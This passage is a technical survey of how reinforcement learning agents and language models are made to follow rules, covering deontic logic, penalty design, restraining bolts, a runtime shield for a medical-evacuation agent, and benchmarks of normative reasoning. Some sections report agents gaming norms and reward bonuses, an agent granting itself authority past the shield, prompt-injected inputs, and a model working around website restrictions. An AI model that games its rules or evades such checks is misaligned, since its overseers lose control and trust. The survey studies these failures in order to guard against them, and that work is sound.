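Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses one reasoning program as both a filter and a source of penalties. This "normative supervisor" turns the current situation into a list of facts, adds the norms, and passes both to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. As a filter, it removes the forbidden actions, or picks the least bad one if all are forbidden. During training, it only checks the agent's action, and the agent receives a fixed penalty if the prover can show that the action is forbidden.

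The test was a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. Winning earns 500 points, and eating the ghost while it is scared earns another 200. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person is not benevolent and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the prover has to derive the ban on eating the ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

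| Training | Filter on in test games? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the breaches but made the agent play badly, because the agent had learned a strategy that involved eating the ghost. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects only at the gate that a road is private and has to turn back. Penalties taught the agent to take the ban into account when planning, but it still ate a ghost about once in seven games. Using the filter and penalties together worked best.

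Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because making every penalty ten times larger doesn't change which policy has the lowest expected total penalty. The result depends on giving that total priority over the game score. One version of the method compares penalties first and uses the score only to break ties. The other multiplies the penalties by a large enough weight and adds them to the score, so somebody still has to find that weight.

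### When the remedy costs as much as the offence

Neufeld states two limits of the method, one of which concerns conflicts between rules. If a parent speeds to get a dying child to hospital, and the duty to hurry outranks the speed limit, the supervisor treats the speeding as fully compliant. That seems right for an emergency nobody could have foreseen. But an agent that gets itself into a conflict through its own choices also receives no penalty, so it doesn't learn to avoid such conflicts.

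The other limit concerns contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose a hospital robot ought to deliver a medicine, and ought to call a nurse if it doesn't. It can do only one thing at a time: deliver, call, or carry on cleaning. The supervisor first needs to know that the robot isn't delivering, or the duty to call never applies. Neufeld suggests adding the chosen action to the facts, but the prover then reasons as follows:

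1. The robot ought to deliver the medicine.
2. Delivering rules out calling and cleaning.
3. So calling and cleaning are both forbidden.
4. The ban on calling rests on a strict rule, so it defeats the duty to call.

The robot therefore receives the same penalty for calling the nurse as for ignoring the problem. Step 3 applies inheritance, the principle behind Ross's paradox and the gentle murder paradox. The prover doesn't use SDL, but the inference still affects a working program's training signal. This is a counterexample to the claim that no output of a working system depends on a paradox. However, Neufeld found it by analysis, and the Pac-Man norms contained no such duty.

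Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the rulebook an action violates. If the lift is broken, the robot can't deliver and has to choose between the other two actions.

| Penalties and rewards | Total for calling | Total for cleaning | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for each action | −1 | −1 | Nothing; it is indifferent |
| −1 for calling, −2 for cleaning | −1 | −2 | To call the nurse |
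| The same, and +3 for cleaning | −1 | +1 | To clean |
| −1 for calling, −5 for cleaning, and +3 for cleaning | −1 | −2 | To call the nurse |

In the third row, the task reward reverses the robot's choice. It also stops the robot from delivering medicine once the lift works again, because cleaning still earns +1 and delivering earns 0. The robot chooses the remedy only if the extra penalty for the worse action exceeds the extra reward for it.

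### A ranking with prices

Graded penalties prevent the contradiction, since −1 and −2 can't contradict each other the way Ow and O¬w do. But they contain the same information as a ranking of outcomes, with delivery at the top, a call to the nurse below it and doing neither at the bottom. The designer has to know that ranking before choosing the numbers. Deducting one point for each broken norm is enough to reproduce the ranking, as it was for the white fence.

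A ranking puts calling above cleaning, but a numeric penalty also determines how much cleaning would make up for not calling. For some duties, the people who wrote the rules would reject any such figure. Numeric penalties are still useful for a learner because they let it compare risks. A robot can learn to set out early if waiting makes a missed delivery more likely, whereas a program that only ranks the options at hand has no basis for doing so. Graded penalties therefore seem to be the solution deontic logicians had already found, in a form that a learning algorithm can use.

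### Remembering the breach

A different problem arises if the robot has to call the nurse after missing the delivery, not as an alternative to making it. The usual learning methods choose an action from the current situation alone, and at five past ten the corridor looks the same whether or not the medicine arrived at ten. If the robot's data doesn't record the missed delivery, a fixed policy has to treat both cases alike, so the robot either calls the nurse every time or never does.

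Hatschka and colleagues ran into this problem when they used their answer set encoding to filter the moves of a trained Pac-Man. One set of norms forbids Pac-Man from eating the blue ghost, forbids him from eating the orange ghost unless he has already eaten a ghost, and requires him to stop for one move after eating any ghost. Once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, their program therefore includes that fact in every later decision. It has to record that Pac-Man ate a ghost even when this breaks no norm, because eating the orange ghost after an earlier ghost is permitted but still obliges him to stop.

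They trained the agent on 250 games and tested the filter on 1,000. With these norms, Pac-Man won 89.9% of games and ate an average of 0.045 ghosts per game, nearly all of them orange. With a simpler set of norms that bans eating either ghost, Pac-Man ate 0.031 ghosts per game under their filter and 0.043 under the original supervisor. The filter also took about a third less time.

### Restraining bolts

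*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general form of memory. The method is named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An outside authority writes its requirements in a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences. Software converts each formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state changes as relevant events occur. The agent learns from its own situation and the states of these automata, so a past event can affect its next choice. It earns extra reward when it satisfies a formula.

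Rewarding compliance can backfire when a norm is conditional, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. Their agent is a merchant who earns 50 points for each piece of wood or ore it collects and 100 for each it sells at market. The rule "if you are at a tree, don't cut wood" counts as satisfied wherever there is no tree, so the merchant earns the compliance bonus there without doing anything relevant to the rule. The logical conditional is true whenever its condition is false, which is also what made rules redundant in SDL.

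In a small worked example with a typical discount on future rewards, the merchant gets more reward from obeying than from cutting the wood only if the bonus exceeds about 103 points per step. But once the bonus exceeds about 60, the merchant gets more reward by staying in an area full of bandits, repeatedly failing to escape and collecting the bonus each time, so no bonus is both large enough to favor obeying and small enough to prevent this behavior.

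Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalise violations instead, following Anderson. Each norm has its own penalty and its own formula describing a breach. To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, they gave the merchant one norm to stay out of dangerous areas (−5) and another to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in one (−120). The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area but could avoid a second. After 5,000 training episodes, it handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second.

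This works only if the automaton resets after each violation. Otherwise, entering the first dangerous area leaves the violation on permanently, as in Anderson's logic with a single flag, and the merchant gains nothing by avoiding the second area.

Neufeld and colleagues found the two penalties by trial and error, and the figures don't measure how serious the breaches are. If they did, keeping one's goods would be 24 times as bad as entering a dangerous area. The penalty for keeping the goods presumably has to be large because it must outweigh how much the merchant loses by surrendering them.

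This scheme handles exceptions differently, by cancelling the penalty with an equal reward. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but a permission to cut it once gave 100 points back. The merchant learned to cut wood exactly once.

### Finding the right penalties

In a later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan remove the trial and error by treating each norm as a separate objective and computing the smallest penalties that enforce a given order of priority. They prove that where the norms don't conflict, the best policy minimises a discounted count of each norm's violations, in which later violations weigh less. At a discount of 0.9 per step, two violations ten steps away together weigh about 0.7, compared with 1 for a violation now, so the agent may break a rule twice later to avoid breaking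 it once now.

The computation also needs a lot of memory. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) report that finding penalties for two norms in a modest environment took up to 256 GB. They replace the computation with a search that trains agents under 100 different combinations of penalties and keeps the combination with the best results.

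They also argue against strict priorities. If avoiding collisions comes before everything else, an automated car never leaves the garage, because every journey carries some risk. A simple form of this had already occurred in 2022, when Neufeld put compliance strictly first in a larger maze and Pac-Man stayed at the starting point, where it could not break any norm. The search instead allows slightly more violations of an important norm if that greatly reduces violations of a lesser one.

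The 2026 test combined a conflict with a contrary-to-duty obligation. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts but must eat one before its score reaches 100, and it must stop for a turn after eating one. The maze measured 5 by 18 squares and had two ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 agents with each of two standard deep learning algorithms and tested every agent over 10,000 games.

With the better algorithm, the agents won 90% of their games and missed the deadline for eating a ghost in 3.3% of them. The second norm makes eating one ghost per game unavoidable, and the agents ate 1.1, compared with 3.6 for agents trained on the score alone. They failed to stop after eating a ghost only about three times in 1,000 games, so they had learned the remedial duty very well. This is the best evidence so far that penalties can teach such a duty.

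The choice of algorithm mattered a lot. Under the first two norms alone, agents trained with the other algorithm won only 18% of games and missed the deadline in 41%. Agents that learned from images of the game instead of a prepared list of features could not learn the conflicting norms at all. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the moves that caused it, and the agents didn't learn to link the two.

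Both of these contrary-to-duty tests made a breach unavoidable. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also tests a remedial duty by forcing the agent to break the primary one and then checking what it ought to do next. Without a forced breach, a test could easily miss a fault in how the agent handles the remedy, since an agent that has learned the primary rule well rarely needs it. Methods that only search among compliant policies have a larger gap, because they have no policy to choose when none complies. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) looks for the policy that best achieves the agent's task while satisfying every norm, and leaves conflicts for later work.

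### Exceptions that the agent can create

An agent can use an exception only if it can detect when the exception applies. In the larger maze, Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Pac-Man's description of the maze included the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour, so it kept avoiding both kinds. Once the description included colour, Pac-Man ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

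Many exceptions also depend on who interprets the rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a pipeline for such cases, called π-NoCCHIO. Several advisers, each representing a party such as the user or the manufacturer, put forward arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The program determines which arguments survive and signals to the learning agent whether it has violated a norm. The paper tests the pipeline on a simulated taxi with norms such as a ban on speeding, and compares two ways of giving compliance priority over the taxi's task.

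Another part of the pipeline learns exceptions from data about behaviour. Alcaraz tests this part's accuracy on standard classification datasets, which can't show whether it confuses exceptions with breaches. If most drivers speed on an empty road at night, the data alone don't show whether the limit has an exception or the drivers are breaking it.

Alcaraz also studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms, for example by creating the conditions under which a norm no longer applies. The tests use small artificial environments that vary whether the agent or something else makes the norm stop applying, and whether the agent can reach its goal while complying fully.

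Rewards make an agent likely to break a rule when doing so triggers a useful exception. Suppose Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts only after it has already eaten a ghost. Each ghost earns 200 points, and eating a forbidden one carries a 300-point penalty. Eating one orange ghost loses 100 points overall, but it makes the second lawful, so eating two gains 100. A penalty high enough to deter one breach can therefore fail when the breach also creates a permission. The designer could raise the penalty above 400 points, or write the exception so that an agent can't trigger it by breaking the rule.

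### A shield that refuses actions

An organisation that buys its model from somebody else may be unable to retrain it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, place a shield between an agent built on such a model and the agent's tools. Their main example is a military agent that arranges medical evacuations. The shield tries each proposed action on a copy of its model of the world and checks where the action takes effect, what happened before it and the content of any text involved. It carries out the action only if the result complies, and otherwise tells the agent why it refused.

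The largest test of the agent and shield together consisted of 400 simulated missions in which the agent had to deliver a casualty's record. The missions varied in whether the fastest medical facility was a forbidden destination, whether the agent could reach a permitted one, whether it already had authority to release the record, and whether the record contained protected data.

| | Without the shield | With the shield |
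|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached a forbidden state | 77% | 0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85% |

The shield blocked at least one action in 308 missions. In 80.5% of these, the agent then delivered the record lawfully, typically after two extra tool calls. The agent abandoned the other 60 because it could not reach a permitted facility.

The agent in this test was a fixed script that had no information about the release rules and was not trained by reward. When the shield rejected a destination, the script tried the next facility, and when authority was missing, the script requested it. The recovery rate therefore depends on the script and on how many missions had a lawful solution, and it doesn't show how often a trained agent would recover.

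The shield also avoids contrary-to-duty obligations by preventing the primary breach. It cannot represent a duty to achieve something later, such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility, an example from Kekatos and colleagues. The 60 abandoned missions therefore count as fully compliant. If the rules also required delivery, each of those missions would contain a breach, and somebody would have to decide what the agent should do next.

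Prevention also depends on covering every route to a violation. Kekatos and colleagues found that three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without passing the relevant check, and that the agent could grant itself the authority it needed. They fixed both faults before producing the final figures, but say they can't be sure they found every fault.

In a smaller experiment, a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, replaced the script, and malicious instructions were planted in its input. The model reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the shield and in none of 12 with it. When the input contained no malicious instructions, the shield still refused an average of 4.6 actions per mission, although only 1 of 12 such missions went wrong without it.

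## Language models that read the rules directly

In every system so far, someone first had to translate the rules into a form such as formulas, code or penalties. A large language model, which has learned to continue text from a large amount of writing, can use the original rulebook and a description of the case to write an answer.

Having a language model read the rules directly looks like the easiest way to avoid the deontic paradoxes. SDL needs an O either inside or outside each conditional, and all four combinations for the error and the warning went wrong. A language model doesn't require that choice, because it takes in "If there is an error, there should be a warning" as written, just as an operator reading the manual does, and operators don't find the sentence puzzling. Ordinary writing also contains a lot of contrary-to-duty advice, such as what to do after missing a dose of medicine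 or a tax deadline, so a model has plenty of examples of how people apply it. The approach also saves labour. Analysts wrote 176 rules by hand for the telephone company's complaints code, whereas a model could start reading the code the day it was published.

A builder who uses a language model to read the rules gives up guarantees. AWS could prove that a matching ban always wins in Cedar because Cedar combines policies by a short, fixed procedure. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model. A model also keeps no record of which rule overrode which. It can generate an explanation on request, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. The answer can also change when somebody rewords the question, and sometimes when they repeat it word for word.

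### Ross's letter again

A language model that reads rules without formulas can still accept the inferences that cause trouble in SDL. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 640 short problems about obligation and permission. In each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a premise. The researchers asked each question in three ways: on its own, with a solved example of each pattern, and with an instruction to think step by step.

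Forty of the problems have the form of Ross's paradox, such as "You must pay your taxes, so you must pay your taxes or evade them." This inference is valid in SDL, but Ozeki and colleagues count rejecting it as correct because most people find it counterintuitive. Given only the question, GPT-4o rejected the inference in 40% of these problems and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%, so both models usually accepted it, as SDL does. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's rejection rate to 100% but Llama's only to 25%. Showing the models a solved example, Ross's original letter case, raised both to 100%, though the researchers warn that such gains may come from matching the sentence pattern.

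The results for free-choice permission are more worrying. With the bare question, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every inference of the form "You may eat cake, so you may eat cake or cookies" and every inference of the form "You may travel to Japan or France, so you may travel to Japan." (This is correct only if two column labels in the published results are swapped, as the paper's text and examples indicate.) Each step looks harmless, but together they turn permission to eat cake into permission to do anything, as in SDL with the free-choice principle.

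Ozeki and colleagues didn't test the combination, and a model that accepts both steps may well reject the conclusion. But then its answers are inconsistent, and a builder can't predict which answer a particular question will produce. GPT-4o was inconsistent on a simpler point. It always accepted that what is not permitted is not obligatory, but it accepted the logically equivalent claim, that what is obligatory is permitted, in only 57% of problems. This is partly due to the test's wording, because some conclusions express permission as "you can choose to", which suggests that the act is optional.

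The content of a rule also affected the answers. GPT-4o accepted the step from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to" in all the problems that fitted common sense, but in only 45% of those that contradicted it. A checker also has to apply the many odd rules that rulebooks contain.

### Spotting a possible breach

Models do better at a task closer to a compliance checker's main job. The psychologist Peter Wason introduced it in 1966 as a four-card puzzle. Suppose the rule is that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. Each card describes one case, with one side saying whether blood was spilled and the other whether the nurse wore gloves. The cards show "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". To find every breach, you have to turn over "blood" and "no gloves". Most people do much better with rules like this one than with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers, where fewer than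 10% choose the right cards.

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 80 problems with deontic rules and 80 with arbitrary ones. With only the question in the prompt, accuracy on the deontic rules ranged from 17.5% for Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, to 100% for gpt-oss-120b. Every model did better on the deontic rules than on the arbitrary ones. Three of the four models designed to reason before answering scored at least 97.5%.

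Weaker models tended to pick cards whose words appear in the rule and to overlook the word "not". When a rule forbade an act, and so named it, gpt-oss-20b picked the card showing that act in 95% of problems, compared with 55% for the card showing an omission, such as "no gloves", when a rule required something. If this tendency carries over to real compliance records, a checker built on such a model would be better at noticing forbidden acts than missed duties, such as Ann's failure to return her library book.

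The puzzle covers only whether a single rule was broken, not what the nurse has to do after treating a patient without gloves.

### Which clause overrides which

Exceptions are harder for models than single rules. A model can apply the general rule and drop an exception without any sign of the omission, which is the mistake OpenFisca's programmers made with French family benefits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, call this "silent scope omission" and built a benchmark, NormBench, to measure it. Its 2,290 items, in Chinese and English, are taken from laws and company policies. For each one, a model must quote the relevant clauses and arrange them in a tree that attaches each exception to the clause it limits.

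Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score for these attachments, 0.25 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.22. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on passages with no exception, 0.18 on passages with one, and 0.07 on passages where an exception had its own exception. The drop for nested exceptions persisted when Chen and colleagues compared passages of similar length, so longer text doesn't explain it.

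The absolute scores probably make the models look worse than they are. GPT-5.2 did badly even without exceptions, so much of the loss must come from the strict format, and Chen and colleagues describe many of the wrong trees as near misses. Even the legally trained annotators initially agreed on the exact arrangement of exceptions only 66% of the time. But the format is the same at every depth, so it doesn't explain why scores fall as exceptions become nested.

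NormBench also shows that a model's reading of a provision can change with the language. It includes 500 Chinese provisions with official English translations. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in both languages, but the average agreement between its Chinese and English trees for the same provision was only 0.38 out of 1. A firm that checked its compliance in both languages could get different verdicts under the same law.

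A correct verdict doesn't prove that a model has handled an exception properly. Zhang (2026), in *NormWorlds-CF*, tests this with small artificial rule systems whose answers a solver can compute. In one, apprentices may not enter an archive, anyone on an emergency rescue may enter, and the second rule takes priority. Alice is an apprentice on a rescue, so she may enter. Deleting the priority changes the right answer to "unresolved conflict", and if there is no rescue, Alice may not enter.

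Small models trained only on the right answers gave perfect verdicts but scored zero at showing why the opposite verdict was wrong, for example by identifying the rule that lost. But they had never practised this task. Models that had practised it and received extra training on their typical mistakes reached about 99% across all the tasks. Training can therefore teach a model to explain correctly which rule won, at least where a solver can check every explanation during training. Zhang still regards full accuracy as an open problem on a harder task, in which models had to describe exactly what changes when somebody edits the rules.

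### Norms that nobody wrote down

Unlike a reader of a statute, a household robot has to supply many of the rules itself. Suppose Jordan asks for "the mug", and there is one clean mug and two dirty ones. The robot should hand over the clean one if Jordan is cooking, but a dirty one if Jordan is washing up. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) present SNIC, a dataset of 9,000 scenes like this, which they generated from 51 they had first tried out on people.

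Twelve models chose the expected object in 44% of scenes on average. When the researchers gave them a list of the norms, the average rose to 71%, and GPT-4.1 improved from 60% to 99.6%. GPT-4.1 could follow the norms once it had them, so almost all of its difficulty was in working out which norm applied. These results are encouraging for plans to give a model a written rulebook, but less so for relying on the model to fill gaps in the rules.

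Two of the nine groups of scenes involve conflicting norms. In one, a robot that is tidying up has to choose between a hazard and a dirty object. The averages cover all nine groups, so they don't separately measure how well models resolve conflicts. The norm for such a scene also states that hazards come first, so a model given the norm doesn't need to resolve the conflict itself. The expected answers are uncertain too, since only 37% and 31% of people's responses in the two conflict groups picked the expected object and nothing else.

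*Reading the Room* (October 2026) also found that models, even "frontier-level" ones, follow a community's norms poorly and unevenly. But the norms in the study mostly concern the form of a text, such as its length, a required ending or an emoji, so the result is weak evidence of how well models follow legal or safety rules.

### Taxes, baggage and evictions

Real rulebooks are longer than any of these examples. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. A model gets the rules and the facts and has to produce an amount or a verdict. It either answers directly or writes the rules and facts as a program for a solver to run. The program is in Prolog, the language used in the British Nationality Act project.

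The researchers selected a hard subset for each of five kinds of task. The table gives the best score among eight general-purpose models on each. The first two rows show accuracy. The others show macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights both possible verdicts equally, so a model can't do well just by always giving the more common one.

| Hard subset | Best direct answer | Best with Prolog |
|---|---|---|
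| Amount of tax owed | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Baggage fees | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Whether a claim about tax is right | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Housing law | 32.1 | 46.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 46.6 for housing law, and either figure is about what random guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. But the researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty, and the subsets are small. The tax figure of 44.4% comes from 35 tasks, so its margin of error is about 16 points.

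Dou and colleagues also examined the Prolog programs for tasks that three OpenAI models failed at every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was getting a fact wrong, such as a person's filing status, and in the baggage fee calculations it was arithmetic. They didn't record how many of the wrong-rule failures came from missing an exception.

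Searching the rules helps strong models considerably. In *DAR*, a follow-up on the same hard subsets, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file and let models look up passages and run calculations. GPT-5.2 went from 30% to 60% on the tax calculations, well above the earlier record of 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 36% to 54%. Weaker models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and several weaker models wrote far more text before reaching their wrong answers. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting switched off, so it could probably score higher than 60%.

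### Letting a solver apply the rules

Having the model write Prolog is a compromise between the two approaches, since the model reads the rules and a solver applies them. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) compared this method with direct answers on 100 tax cases. They used nine sections of the US tax code, lightly edited to remove ambiguities. They counted a case as unanswered if the program crashed or ran for more than ten seconds.

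| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, with Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, with Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, two direct answers that must match | 73 | 9 | 18 |

With the solver, both models gave fewer wrong answers. The o3 model also gave more right answers, but GPT-5 gave 23 fewer. Whether that trade is worthwhile for GPT-5 depends on what an error costs. Jurayj and colleagues count $270 for an unanswered case, the average cost of filing a US tax return. For a wrong answer, they count the overpaid tax or the penalty on a large underpayment. By this measure, the solver reduced the average cost per case from $6,432 to $47 for o3 and from $299 to $123 for GPT-5.

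The last row shows that a builder can get much of this caution without a solver. Asking GPT-5 twice and accepting only matching answers left fewer wrong answers than Prolog did and kept most of the right ones. Its estimated cost was higher, at $219, because a few of the remaining errors were expensive, but the margin of error on that estimate is more than $219. An auditor can also read the Prolog to find the line that went wrong, which isn't possible with two matching answers.

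A solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the program. If the model leaves out an exception when it writes the program, the solver will apply the rule without that exception. This risk is considerable. When Chen and colleagues had a strong model draft the trees for NormBench, their annotators had to correct 60% of a sample of 200. The model that Kaewsawee and colleagues used on university policies turned many permissions into obligations. Experts can reduce the risk by translating the statute once and leaving only the facts of each case to the model. Jurayj and colleagues also tried this, adding five similar solved cases to each question. With that help, ordinary chat models did better than models designed to reason at length.

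The choice of logic matters again once there is a solver. Plain Prolog is enough for tax, because what somebody owes depends on definitions, as British citizenship does. Rules about breaches may need more than Prolog. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) pairs language models with several formal logics, including a version of Carmo and Jones's. A solver derives whatever its axioms imply, so the explosion in the 1997 version of that logic would occur however well the language model had read the rules.

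### Duties after a breach

The tests cover violations, exceptions and conflicts unevenly.

| Test | Violations | Exceptions | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozeki and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Abe and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes, including nested ones | Only between exceptions |
| Zhang | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abrams and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in two of nine groups |
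| DeonticBench | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately |

None of them gives a model a set of contrary-to-duty rules and scores what it concludes. SNIC comes closest, because some of its norms require repairing an earlier breach, such as clearing up broken glass, but the model only has to pick an object. No published work seems to test a current model directly on such rules. This is a serious gap, because the main reason to use language models here is that they should understand "if you break this, do that" as people do.

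It would be easy to build a test from the white fence example. One question could describe an inland cottage with a brown fence. The model should report two breaches and recommend removing the fence, or painting it white if it has to stay. Another question could describe a cottage without a fence, and the model should not suggest adding a white one. Repeating both questions with the rules reordered or reworded would show whether the model's answers stay the same.

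The best models of late 2026 might well pass, because the rules are short and these models solve far harder problems in other fields. The newest leading models in the tests above, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from the end of 2025, so the published scores for exceptions and tax probably understate what current models can do. Passing a test about one fence would not show how reliably a model handles a remedial duty in a long rulebook, where the duty and the ban it depends on may be many pages apart.

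### Reading a rule and following it

An agent can interpret a rule correctly and then break it because the rule keeps it from finishing its task. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that when its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Better scores on reading tests won't necessarily change this behaviour, which is one reason to put an external policy engine between a model and its tools.

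Microsoft has proposed a rule for this choice. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody yet knows how well models will follow it.

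The draft ranks a failed task with every rule intact above a finished task with a broken rule. Many solutions for contrary-to-duty obligations also rank outcomes, and the shield around the medical evacuation agent enforced this same ranking from outside the agent. The ranking is easy to apply when stopping breaks no rule. It is less helpful to a hospital robot that ought to deliver a medicine and finds a door it is forbidden to open, because failing the task then also breaks a rule.

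The priority also applies before the model has broken a rule. Once the model has got around a restriction, someone has to have written a rule for whether it should undo what it did, report it, or leave everything untouched for an investigator, as well as whether it should finish or abandon the task.
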